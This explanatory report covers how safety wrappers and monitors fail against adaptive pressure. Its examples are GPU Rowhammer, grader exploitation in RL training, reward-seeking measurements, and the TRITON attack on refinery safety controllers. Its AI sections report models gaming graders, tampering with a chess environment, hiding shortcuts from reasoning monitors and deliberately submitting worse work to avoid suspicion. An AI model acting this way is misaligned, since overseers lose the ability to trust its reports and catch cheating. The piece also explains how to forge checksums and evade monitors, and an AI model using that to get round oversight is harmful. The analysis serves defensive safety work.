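Shared hardware can leak information through timing, and shared memory can also let one program change another's data. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, and stray radiation occasionally flips one. Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each word, a small block of data. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) explains that ordinary versions can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. If three or more bits flip, the memory may "correct" the word to a wrong value without reporting an error.

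This is ample protection against rare, scattered flips. A gigabyte contains about 67 million 16-byte words. If 10 bits flip at random places before the memory corrects any of them, the chance that two fall in the same word is about one in 1.5 million.

In an effect called Rowhammer, a program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until bits flip there. The program needs no permission to write to those rows, and each of its accesses is legal. Flips that would otherwise be spread over years and across the whole memory can then occur within hours, in places that depend on what the program accesses. If the number of flips rises a thousandfold and they still land at random, the number of memory words with two flips rises about a millionfold, and the number with three about a billionfold.

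Researchers have known of the effect in ordinary computer memory for over a decade, but only recently demonstrated it in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. In 2025, *GPUHammer* reported eight bit flips on one NVIDIA workstation card with error correction switched off, after 30 hours of testing on each of four sections of its memory. Two other cards showed none. At that rate, error correction looked like a sufficient defence, and NVIDIA recommended it.

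A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found access patterns that caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, again with error correction off. These included 387 words with two flips and two words with three. The most vulnerable card had about 94,000 flips in the quarter of a gigabyte tested. If that many flips were scattered at random, two would land in the same word about 265 times, and the researchers found 306. The patterns therefore caused so many flips that two regularly landed in the same word without needing to be aimed there, a coincidence that was once rare enough for error correction to neglect.

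With error correction on, one card had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the card unusable until someone resets it, which takes up to 20 minutes in the cloud. An attacker could keep such a card out of service up to a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also showed that an ordinary user could gain control of the system despite error correction. They reported the problem to NVIDIA and the major cloud companies in April 2026.

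A calculation in Rushby's 1999 report shows how much the old reasoning relied on chance. He considers partitions enforced by checks inside the programs' own code, which a bit flip might disable. A program shares its processor with n others, and each has a probability p of suffering a random flip. With probability q, that flip makes it write into some other program's memory. More neighbours mean more stray writes, but each write is proportionately less likely to hit any particular program, so n cancels out. Sharing the processor raises the program's risk only from p to

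p(1 + q)

Rushby reasonably concludes that the increase is unlikely to matter. But if a neighbour can cause flips, p is no longer a fixed property of the hardware. If it can also influence where they occur, n no longer cancels out, because the neighbour can target one victim.

An AI model that only produces text has little control over which memory cells the GPU reads. A model that writes and runs its own GPU programs has the ordinary user access that Lin and colleagues assume for an attacker. However, *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* notes that searching for bit flips that get past error correction triggers detectable errors. Operators would have some warning if they treated a burst of corrected errors as a possible attack and not only as a sign of wear.

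### Which guarantees survive

A partition's guarantee holds against an adversary if its proof covers all possible software in the other partition and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The proofs for seL4's memory separation and for fixed-timetable scheduling meet the first condition, but neither covers memory chips in which one partition's reads can change another partition's data in an adjacent row.

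Hardware can also depart from its specification in more ordinary ways. Rushby mentions reports that some versions of common processors had instructions that let an ordinary program halt the whole machine, and cites a list of 102 bugs found in one Intel processor family by 1995. A component that writes its own machine code could deliberately use such a flaw if it knew about it.

Designers can avoid many of these assumptions by sharing less hardware, as Mohan and colleagues did by putting the monitor and the fallback on a separate chip.

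Separate hardware protects the wrapper, but the component can still leak information through a channel the designers approved, such as an AI model's answers. Rushby's report describes a proof method in which engineers remove the intended connections between partitions and show that the partitions are then completely isolated. He notes that this does not rule out hidden messages sent over an intended connection once the engineers restore it.

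## Do learning systems press against their limits without intending to?

In the timing and Rowhammer experiments, researchers wrote the attacking programs and knew what they were attacking. A learned component can reach a wrapper's weak points without anyone intending it to. Training scores many behaviours and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If engineers leave the wrapper on during training, it affects the scores, so training also selects behaviour that scores well only because the wrapper is there. This is the middle of the three grades of pressure, stronger than ordinary bugs and weaker than deliberate planning.

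### How a habit spreads

Suppose a learning system drives a car towards an obstacle, and a fallback brakes whenever the car would otherwise crash. At first, the system brakes by itself in 90% of training runs and scores 10 points. In the other 10%, it keeps its speed and leaves the braking to the fallback, so the car arrives sooner and scores 12. If each round of training multiplies each behavior's share by an amount proportional to its score, the odds of relying on the fallback grow by a fifth every round. The system relies on the fallback in more than 50% of runs after 13 rounds and more than 90% after 25.

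Like the traffic-light controller in the earlier example, this component needs no plan to develop the habit. Without the wrapper, the habit would end in a crash, and if a crash scores zero, it would disappear after one round. Developers can reverse the trend by subtracting 3 points for every intervention. The habit then scores 9, and after 25 rounds it makes up less than 1% of runs.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the general rule. If w is the score of a run, z is the level of some trait in it, and a bar marks an average, then

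change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w Δz] / w̄

The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if runs that have it tend to score higher. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait as training copies the behaviour. In the car example, the trait is either present or absent and doesn't change in copying, so the second term is zero. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2, or 0.18. Dividing it by the average score of 10.2 shows that the habit gains about 1.8 percentage points in the first round.

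Because the selection term contains a correlation, a trait can spread without causing high scores, as long as it occurs in the same runs as something that does. Biologists call this hitchhiking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tracked features of its internal activity. They froze the part of the network that determines how strongly each feature responds to a given answer, so that only selection could change the features' averages. Over 20 training steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction its average moved, though not with exactly how far.

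Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing language models in similar terms. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, and selection strengthens or weakens these patterns. On this view, "accelerate and let the fallback brake" can be one of many such patterns and need not serve any wider aim.

### Training with the wrapper on

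Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran an early controlled test of whether this happens. They trained 880 agents, 10 in each of 88 settings, using a different random seed, which fixes the chance events of a training run, for each of the 10. They then ran each trained agent 100 times, both with the wrapper on and with it off. They call an agent dependent if it needs the wrapper to be safe and successful.

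In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The wrapper enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The agent earns reward for getting closer and for docking, and loses reward for crashing. In some settings it also loses a thousandth of a point for every step in which the wrapper intervenes.

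The table gives success rates for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, run with a wrapper that simulates the fallback to check whether it could still recover.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with wrapper | Success without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
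| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, agents trained without the penalty lost 58 percentage points when the wrapper was switched off. Agents trained with the penalty lost 27 points, but they also did worse than the others with the wrapper on. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did just as well without the wrapper as with it, while those trained without the penalty were mediocre either way. The pendulum agents never triggered the wrapper in the tests, so they did not depend on it.

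In the pendulum task, one change to the training record did make agents dependent on the wrapper. Whenever the fallback overrode the agent, the record listed the fallback's command as if the agent had chosen it, so the agent never learned the value of its own bad commands. With the wrapper on, these agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, with about 28 interventions per run, but with it off, their runs ended after 65 steps on average.

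Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, and that the seed helps determine which ones do. With only ten seeds per setting, part of the difference between two and three dimensions could be due to chance.

Agents can also rely on a wrapper without it showing in their success rates. In tests of a second kind of wrapper, which uses a boundary computed in advance, agents trained without the penalty docked in 85% of runs with the wrapper and 83% without it. But without the wrapper they broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps, while agents trained with the penalty did so in about one step in 565.

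Agents trained with neither a wrapper nor a penalty also broke the limits in about half of their steps, so the wrapper didn't teach these agents to speed. The reward gave them no reason to slow down. The wrapper did change the consequence of speeding, because during training it corrected the agents without penalizing them.

### Relying on a wrapper and getting past it

An agent that depends on its wrapper has not necessarily found a way around it. Hamilton and colleagues measured what agents do without the wrapper, and did not test whether any agent had found a gap in it. Even a fully dependent agent can be safe as long as the wrapper works. The proof for the braking car, for example, already covers a controller that accelerates whenever it can.

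Dependence still makes a system more fragile because the wrapper has to intervene more often. In the docking test with the precomputed boundary, it intervened 242 times per run for agents trained without the penalty and 1.1 times for those trained with it. If one intervention in 100,000 failed, regardless of what the agent did, agents trained without the penalty would have a failure about every 400 runs, and those trained with it about every 92,000. The component also stops being a second line of defence, so engineers who multiply its failure rate by the wrapper's would be counting protection that training has removed.

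A dependent component also spends much of its time at the edge of the envelope. If the engineers have made the envelope slightly too wide, the component can end up in the gap without searching for it, because training it to maximize reward has already pushed it to the edge.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) shows how a wrapper can encourage bolder behaviour. The paper's component chooses a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals reduce communication but leave fewer chances to correct mistakes. The reward rises with the interval, and each override by the wrapper subtracts 100 points. On a simulated pendulum, the best policies averaged 0.385 seconds between updates when trained with the wrapper, and 0.266 seconds when trained without it or its penalty. Across the pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a small drone, intervals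 were 1.27 to 1.84 times as long with the wrapper.

Haroon and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it is one, because the component can learn efficient behaviour that would be too dangerous to explore without protection. But the policies' long intervals came with larger swings. Added up over a run, the pendulum's deviation from upright was about 23 times as large as under a conventional controller that also varied its intervals. When the researchers weighted long intervals heavily enough, some policies overshot and triggered the wrapper repeatedly.

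The best policies seldom triggered the wrapper. For the cart, it intervened in about 0.04% of decisions. But when the researchers made the cart 30% lighter without retraining the policy, the figure rose to 13.9%. A low intervention rate therefore reflects the test conditions more than the component.

The comparison appears to be between separately trained policies, so it measures how the wrapper affects training. Unlike Hamilton and colleagues' test, it cannot show whether a policy trained with the wrapper would fail without it. Neither experiment is evidence of strategy, because the agents were small networks that turned a few measurements into a command, and simple selection is enough to explain what they learned.

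### Search outside the design

Selection can also use effects that no designer listed. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a programmable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The algorithm, which contained no model of electronics, varied the configurations at random, scored them on the real chip and bred from the best over thousands of generations.

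The resulting circuit worked without a clock, which an engineer would normally have used for such a task, and needed fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells. Some of the cells it used had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They presumably affected the output by another physical route, such as a shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

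This is a problem for any isolation argument that begins with a list of channels, because blind search can use a channel nobody thought to list if doing so improves the score. Thompson's algorithm had an unusually good opportunity to find one, however, because every score came from the physical chip. A controller that trains in a simulator can exploit only what the simulator contains. Most rewards for language models don't depend on electrical side effects, although a reward for fast code depends on the timing of shared hardware.

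### Gaps in a grader

For a language model, the limit that matters most during training is often the grader, the program or model that scores its output. A grader scores actions afterwards instead of blocking them as a wrapper does, but it can have a similar kind of gap, where bad work scores well.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first grader scored how concerning the findings were, and the second checked for a behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to exploit both graders by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. This is especially relevant to wrappers because an auditor is a kind of monitor, so selection can corrupt the monitor as well as the component it checks.

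A better grader, which compared two investigations of the same target, largely solved the problem. Half of the training examples were meant to limit false alarms. The small model then scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model. Changing the grader would have been less likely to help if the exploitation had come from a settled aim to deceive. The result fits selection better, though it doesn't rule out that the model adjusts to whatever its grader can detect.

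Models also exploit gaps in tasks that they didn't train on. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win against a chess engine too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, and the earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. Since the models did not learn these tricks over many scored games, they either carried over a general habit or worked out the trick on the spot. We can't tell which from these rates alone. The rates also don't establish hostility, because the models were told to win.

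Some newer cases look more like planning. Anthropic documented one in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might make an observer suspicious. One case shows that such reasoning occurs, but not how often.

### A penalty that selected for silence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

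Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted admissions would have shown a fall of about 10%, and one that counted suspicious words a fall of 61%, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

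Selection can produce this result without any intention to hide. Attempts that took a shortcut without mentioning it avoided the penalty and kept the reward, so training made silence more common. In a comparable training run whose penalty did not cover the reasoning, the rate of mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large one. We also can't tell from the figures whether the model concealed its reasoning or merely stopped writing down certain words, though the outcome is the same for a monitor that reads the text. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

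### Learning what the grader wants

The evidence so far mostly concerns particular tricks. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Such a model would be hard to recognize, because it would behave well whenever the grader rewarded good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward or following its developer's wishes (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the second learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model cares only about the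 leadership's wishes, the first copy should break the promise less often than the second. If the model seeks reward, the first copy should break it more often, because it believes that the grader rewards finishing the task.

They applied this to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
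|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also taught the models trivial preferences held by the grader, such as for one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose on average during training. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts between other parties. Training therefore seems to have made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more obedient in general.

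The car that leaves its braking to the fallback has a fixed habit, and it would need many more training runs to adapt to a different wrapper. The late o3 snapshot changed its behaviour after reading about a different grader, though it was not rewarded for doing so on the promise task. A component like this could start exploiting a new gap in a monitor as soon as it believed the gap existed.

The design can't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues call it reward-seeking whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Models with either motive would behave alike under supervision but might behave very differently without it. The method can also miss reward-seeking, because some models recognized the setup as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that. The snapshots had no safety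 training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 may differ in how much reinforcement learning they had or what tasks it covered, and we can't tell from two models which difference matters.

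Højmark and colleagues did find that training can strengthen the tendency in another open model, gpt-oss-120b. A version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference on other tasks by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers an explanation of why such a trait would spread. It divides the change in a trait's frequency among separate training pressures, and predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 updates. If all of them use one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded 1,000 times, and so can the general strategy of pleasing the grader. If the updates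 are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be rewarded only 10 times, while the general strategy can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

This complicates the usual advice to train a model on varied tasks to avoid overfitting to any one of them. Variety probably weakens tricks that depend on a gap in one wrapper, but it may strengthen a general tendency to search for what each wrapper checks.

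The same mechanism can spread good traits. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) rewarded a small open model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved in subject areas kept out of training and became harder to corrupt by telling it to play a bad character. This reproduced an earlier result from OpenAI, though the effect was much weaker in other models. Selection favours gaps only when the reward does, so a developer who can reward the intended behaviour accurately can use the same pressure to reinforce it.

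### No sabotage under temptation

Dragan and Popa also report evidence against the more alarming interpretations. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. If every model that exploits a grader also opposed oversight, some sabotage should have appeared in these tests.

A negative result like this covers only the situations the testers thought of and the incentives they offered. A model that recognized the tests might also have behaved better than it otherwise would, as some did in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. Still, selection alone would predict this combination of occasional gaming and no sabotage, because gaming a grader raises the score during training, while sabotaging a monitor doesn't if the monitor has no influence on the score.

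That condition is partly under the developer's control. If a developer trains a model against a monitor's verdicts, evading the monitor also raises the model's score, so training can select for evasion, as it selected for silence in Google's accidental run. Keeping the monitor out of training avoids this direct pressure. Some pressure can return indirectly if developers use the monitor's reports to choose which version of a model to keep, because they are more likely to keep a version that evades the monitor.

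## What happened when safety systems built for accidents met attackers?

Training against a monitor is a recent worry, but people have long attacked protections that engineers designed for accidents. Many industrial safety systems resemble the wrappers described so far. A small certified part guards a large uncertified one, and the certificate depends heavily on failure rates.

### Safety messages on an untrusted network

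Suppose a sensor on a guard door has to signal to a robot's controller whether the door is open. Under the black channel principle, the switches, routers and converters between them don't need safety approval. The devices at the two ends are designed for a network that may lose, delay or garble any message, and they check each message themselves. Control Design's *The Hidden Safety Network* explains that the network equipment is then neither trusted nor safety-related. In effect, the network is the wrapped component, and the checks at its ends are the wrapper. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Industrial communication networks* (2021), a general standard for safety messages on factory networks, builds on this principle.

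Engineers chose the safety checks by listing what could go wrong. PROFINET University's *PROFIsafe Profile* lists the possible errors for PROFIsafe, a protocol that carries safety messages over ordinary industrial networks. It attributes repeated, deleted and inserted messages to malfunctioning network devices. For example, a faulty device might repeat an old report that a door is closed after someone has opened it. The usual checks catch these accidents, but an attacker who understands the checks can satisfy each one.

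| Accident | Check | How an attacker can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| A device repeats an old message | Running number | Give the message the next number |
| A message arrives late or never | Time limit | Send a false message on time |
| An ordinary message looks like a safety message | Codename for sender and receiver | Copy the codename or work it out |
| Interference changes some bits | Checksum | Compute the checksum of the false message |

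The checksum shows the difference most clearly. A 32-bit checksum has 4,294,967,296 possible values, so a randomly corrupted message matches its checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases. The OPC Foundation, an industry body with a safety protocol of its own, turns a similar figure into a failure rate. It assumes a certain number of communication errors per hour and multiplies this by the chance that the checksum misses one, which is at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. With one error per hour, the result is

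1 × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected errors per hour

or about one in 285,000 years. Walter (2025), in a lecture for Siemens, gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for communication at SIL 3, the second strictest of the four safety integrity levels. The protocol meets this limit comfortably.

But anyone who knows the formula can compute a valid checksum for a false message, and the receiver will accept it every time. An attacker who sends one such message per hour raises the rate of undetected errors from 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to 1 per hour. The checksum works exactly as before, but the assumption that whatever alters a message does so without regard to the formula no longer holds.

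Mixing a hidden value into the checksum does little to stop an attacker. Suppose a toy checksum flips a bit of the hidden value wherever the message has a 1. If the hidden value is 1100 and the message is 0110, the checksum is 1010. An attacker who changes the message to 0111 can flip the last bit of the checksum to match, giving 1011, without learning the hidden value. Cyclic redundancy checks, the usual checksums in industrial protocols, are more complicated but have the same weakness, because for messages of a given length, the same change to the message always changes the checksum in the same way.

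*On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control* (Åkerberg, 2009) showed that an attacker could take control of safety-critical devices on a network by altering PROFIsafe messages, without the protocol's safety measures detecting the change. Plants at the time relied on firewalls to keep intruders out, and nothing else protected the safety messages if an intruder got past them. Åkerberg proposed adding security modules to the protocol.

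A keyed code, which depends on a secret key as well as the message, restores the bound. If the code is 32 bits long and the key stays secret, a forged message has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, even if the attacker knows the formula. The code must also cover the running number, or the attacker could renumber an old, genuine message.

This bound applies to each attempt. At 1,000 forgeries per second, an attacker would succeed after about 50 days on average. At one per hour, it would take about 490,000 years. The OPC Foundation's protocol already has a suitable limit, because a safety function becomes practically unusable if errors occur more than once per 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the required safety level. Its designers needed this limit to justify their assumed error rate, but with a keyed code it would also slow guessing. An attacker could still stop the machine by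 sending bad messages or cutting the cable.

### How attackers reached a refinery's safety controllers

In 2017 attackers got into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system is a wrapper, separate from the computers that run the plant. Its fallback is to shut the process down if, for example, a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The plant's system used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric, and investigators have called the malware written for them TRITON, TRISIS and HatMan.

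The controllers were well protected against random faults. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos. If one processor disagrees with the other two, perhaps because of a flipped bit, the controller takes it out of service. Schneider Electric advertises on its *Tricon* page more than a billion hours of operation without a failure on demand, and certification up to SIL 3. Voting protects against a fault in one processor, but if an attacker replaces the program that all three run, the processors can agree on the wrong output.

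The attackers first entered the company's office network, then moved through the plant's control network to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports a conference talk by Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response. He said the plant's design was secure on paper, but the buffer zone meant to separate the two networks was poorly configured.

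Once inside the safety network, the attackers faced few remaining defenses. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency, found that the protocol used to program the controllers required no authentication. The main remaining barrier was a physical key switch on each controller. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* notes that the malware could install itself only if the switch was in the "program" position. Someone had left the switch in that position while the plant was running.

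Dragos had concluded in 2017 that the malware used no inherent flaw in the product. CISA later identified one, which gave the malware full control of the controller's software. The malware then disabled a self-check that compares the running software with its stored original. That check works well against accidental corruption, which does not target the check itself. Once the malware was in place, turning the key back would not have stopped its commands.

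The assumption of isolation failed here. The safety system had its own controllers, but their independence depended on a firewall setting and the position of a key, and the calculation behind the SIL 3 rating included neither.

### A shutdown that looked like a fault

The attackers' first attempt, in June 2017, failed. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the safety system detected an early version of the malware and began an emergency shutdown within minutes.

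Gutmanis said that Schneider attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure and missed several warning signs. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the plant's operator had removed the main processors from one controller, which cut their power and erased their memory, and had sent them to Schneider's laboratory. The laboratory found nothing wrong with the hardware and returned it.

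This would have been a reasonable response to a random fault. A brief upset can stop a processor without damaging it and probably won't happen again soon, so a processor that passes its tests can go back into service. But passing a hardware test is weak evidence that no one has attacked the software. The attackers stayed in the network for two more months, and in August six controllers shut down. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a report from the research organization MITRE, note that the plant called in cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. They recommend training operators to consider whether an attack caused a system fault.

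FireEye, the security company that investigated the August shutdown, concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while preparing to cause physical damage. TechTarget reports that the attackers could have stopped the plant with a simple halt command, but instead tried several times to install working control logic.

The FBI attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports FireEye's finding that the controllers stopped when a comparison of the program code on their redundant processors failed. So a check of the kind engineers use against hardware faults interrupted the attack. Jeffries and colleagues credit the controller's internal mechanisms with the safe outcome.

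The plant can't count on the same outcome next time, though. In CISA's report, testers corrected known bugs in the malware and confirmed that it could then run code of their choice on a controller. Unlike an accident, the attackers were also trying to learn from their failure. The FBI says that after August they broke into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded.

### When two failures stop being independent

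Disabling a safety system causes physical harm only if something also goes wrong with the plant's process. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes US analysts as saying that safety controllers do not run the process, so a process that is working correctly will keep working without them.

As with redundant monitors, the usual calculation assumes that failures of the process and the safety system are independent. Suppose a process becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and the safety system fails on one such occasion in 1,000. That gives one accident in 10,000 years. An attacker who disables the safety system raises this to one in 10 years. An attacker who also controls the process can cause a dangerous state while the safety system is off, rather than wait for one.

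CISA considered it very likely that the attackers had a second tool for the process itself, but nobody had found one. Gutmanis thought the worst outcome would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide. Dragos pointed out that causing such damage deliberately takes detailed knowledge of the plant, and that a plant normally has other layers of protection. Some of these are mechanical, such as the pressure relief valves and dikes that Jeffries and colleagues mention, and no one can reprogram them over a network. This is the best argument for a second protection of a different kind, because the attacker would need a different method to defeat it.

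Attackers may also hide what an industrial process is doing. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes an indictment of an employee of a Russian defence research institute over the TRITON attack. The indictment alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, but no court has tested the allegation.

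Stuxnet, which altered the code of centrifuge controllers in Iran's nuclear programme, had already used this kind of deception. It recorded normal readings and played them back while it interfered with the machines. This broke the assumption that normal-looking readings show the plant's current state. Recorded readings can pass any plausibility test because they were once accurate, so the limits on corrupted sensors described earlier apply directly.

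### What changed in the standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, already covered deliberate attacks before TRITON. Under its 2010 edition, engineers should analyse security threats if their hazard analysis shows that malevolent or unauthorized action is reasonably foreseeable. It refers them to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial cybersecurity, for guidance. But the plant had installed the affected equipment in 2007, three years before that edition, according to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018). Safety equipment often runs for decades, so new clauses in a standard may take a long time to affect the equipment in use.

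After the attack, Schneider recommended the "zones and conduits" approach of IEC 62443, in which engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection between zones. The OPC Foundation's *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026), which gives joint advice from the organizations behind several major industrial protocols, builds on the same standard. The specification for PROFINET, the network that PROFIsafe commonly runs on, has also added cryptographic protection for future products.

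Aviation similarly added a separate process. DO-326A, which the standards body RTCA published in 2014, covers deliberate electronic interference with aircraft, while DO-178C still covers errors in their software. For AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety, discusses adversarial and deliberately malicious inputs, but technical reports offer guidance, not requirements.

These measures change the engineers' task more than they change the hardware. A failure rate can stay valid for years if the equipment and its surroundings stay the same, but a security analysis goes out of date when someone finds a new flaw. It also depends on secrets staying protected. Later Triconex controllers, for example, check a digital signature before accepting a new program. CISA warns that the signing certificates are on the programming workstation, so an attacker who controls it could sign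 a malicious program.

Schneider fixed the flaw that TRITON exploited in a version released in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older controllers were still in use. Most of the FBI's other recommendations are meant to keep the safety system isolated in practice. It advises plants to lock the controllers in cabinets, audit the physical keys, raise an alarm whenever a switch is in the "program" position, and use one-way gateways for any application that needs data from the safety system. A one-way gateway's protection can hold regardless of what software runs on the other side, which makes it closer to the guarantees that need no threat model.

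### Attackers who adapt

Defences for AI models have failed in a similar way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. Those low rates were measured against fixed or weak attacks, just as the checksum's 1 in 4.3 billion chance of missing an error applies to random corruption.

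In all these cases the attackers were people outside the system. The Saudi plant's safety system was there to guard against the computers that ran the plant, and those computers did not plan anything. An AI component would start inside, with whatever access its job requires, while the plant's attackers had to work their way in. Jeffries and colleagues cite an estimate that the attackers spent at least a year in the company's network before they reached the safety system. But the attackers also arrived with a goal, and the plant's engineers had no chance to train, inspect or test them beforehand, as engineers can with an AI component. TRITON is therefore good evidence of how an accident protection can fail once someone attacks it, but not of how likely an AI component is to attack one.

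## What does assuming an adversary add to the safety tax?

Protecting against attackers like those at the refinery usually adds more to the safety tax than protecting against faults, and how much more depends on the attacker. No wrapper can withstand an attacker who can do anything, including replace the wrapper, so security engineers start by writing down what their attacker can do.

### Choosing an adversary

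The goals, knowledge, access and resources in a threat model all affect the design. Suppose a company lets an AI model write software on a computer that also holds customer records. Its engineers might assume that the model is trying to send the records to someone outside, knows how the wrapper works, can run any program inside its own partition and can make 10,000 attempts a day. Given that goal, they have to close covert channels as well as protect the records from changes, and given that access, they have to consider Rowhammer. At 10,000 attempts a day, a monitor that misses one random attempt in a million would fail about every 100 days.

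Engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole design except for secret keys. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed this rule for military ciphers in 1883. People can replace a leaked key in minutes but may need years to replace a leaked design. The rule adds to the safety tax because it excludes simple checks that work only while nobody understands them. The assumption is realistic for an AI model, since its training data may include the wrapper's manuals or source code.

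Standards bodies have defined graded threat models so that engineers don't have to write one from scratch for every product. IEC 62443, the series that Schneider recommended after the refinery attack, has four security levels.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | – | – | – |
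| 2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

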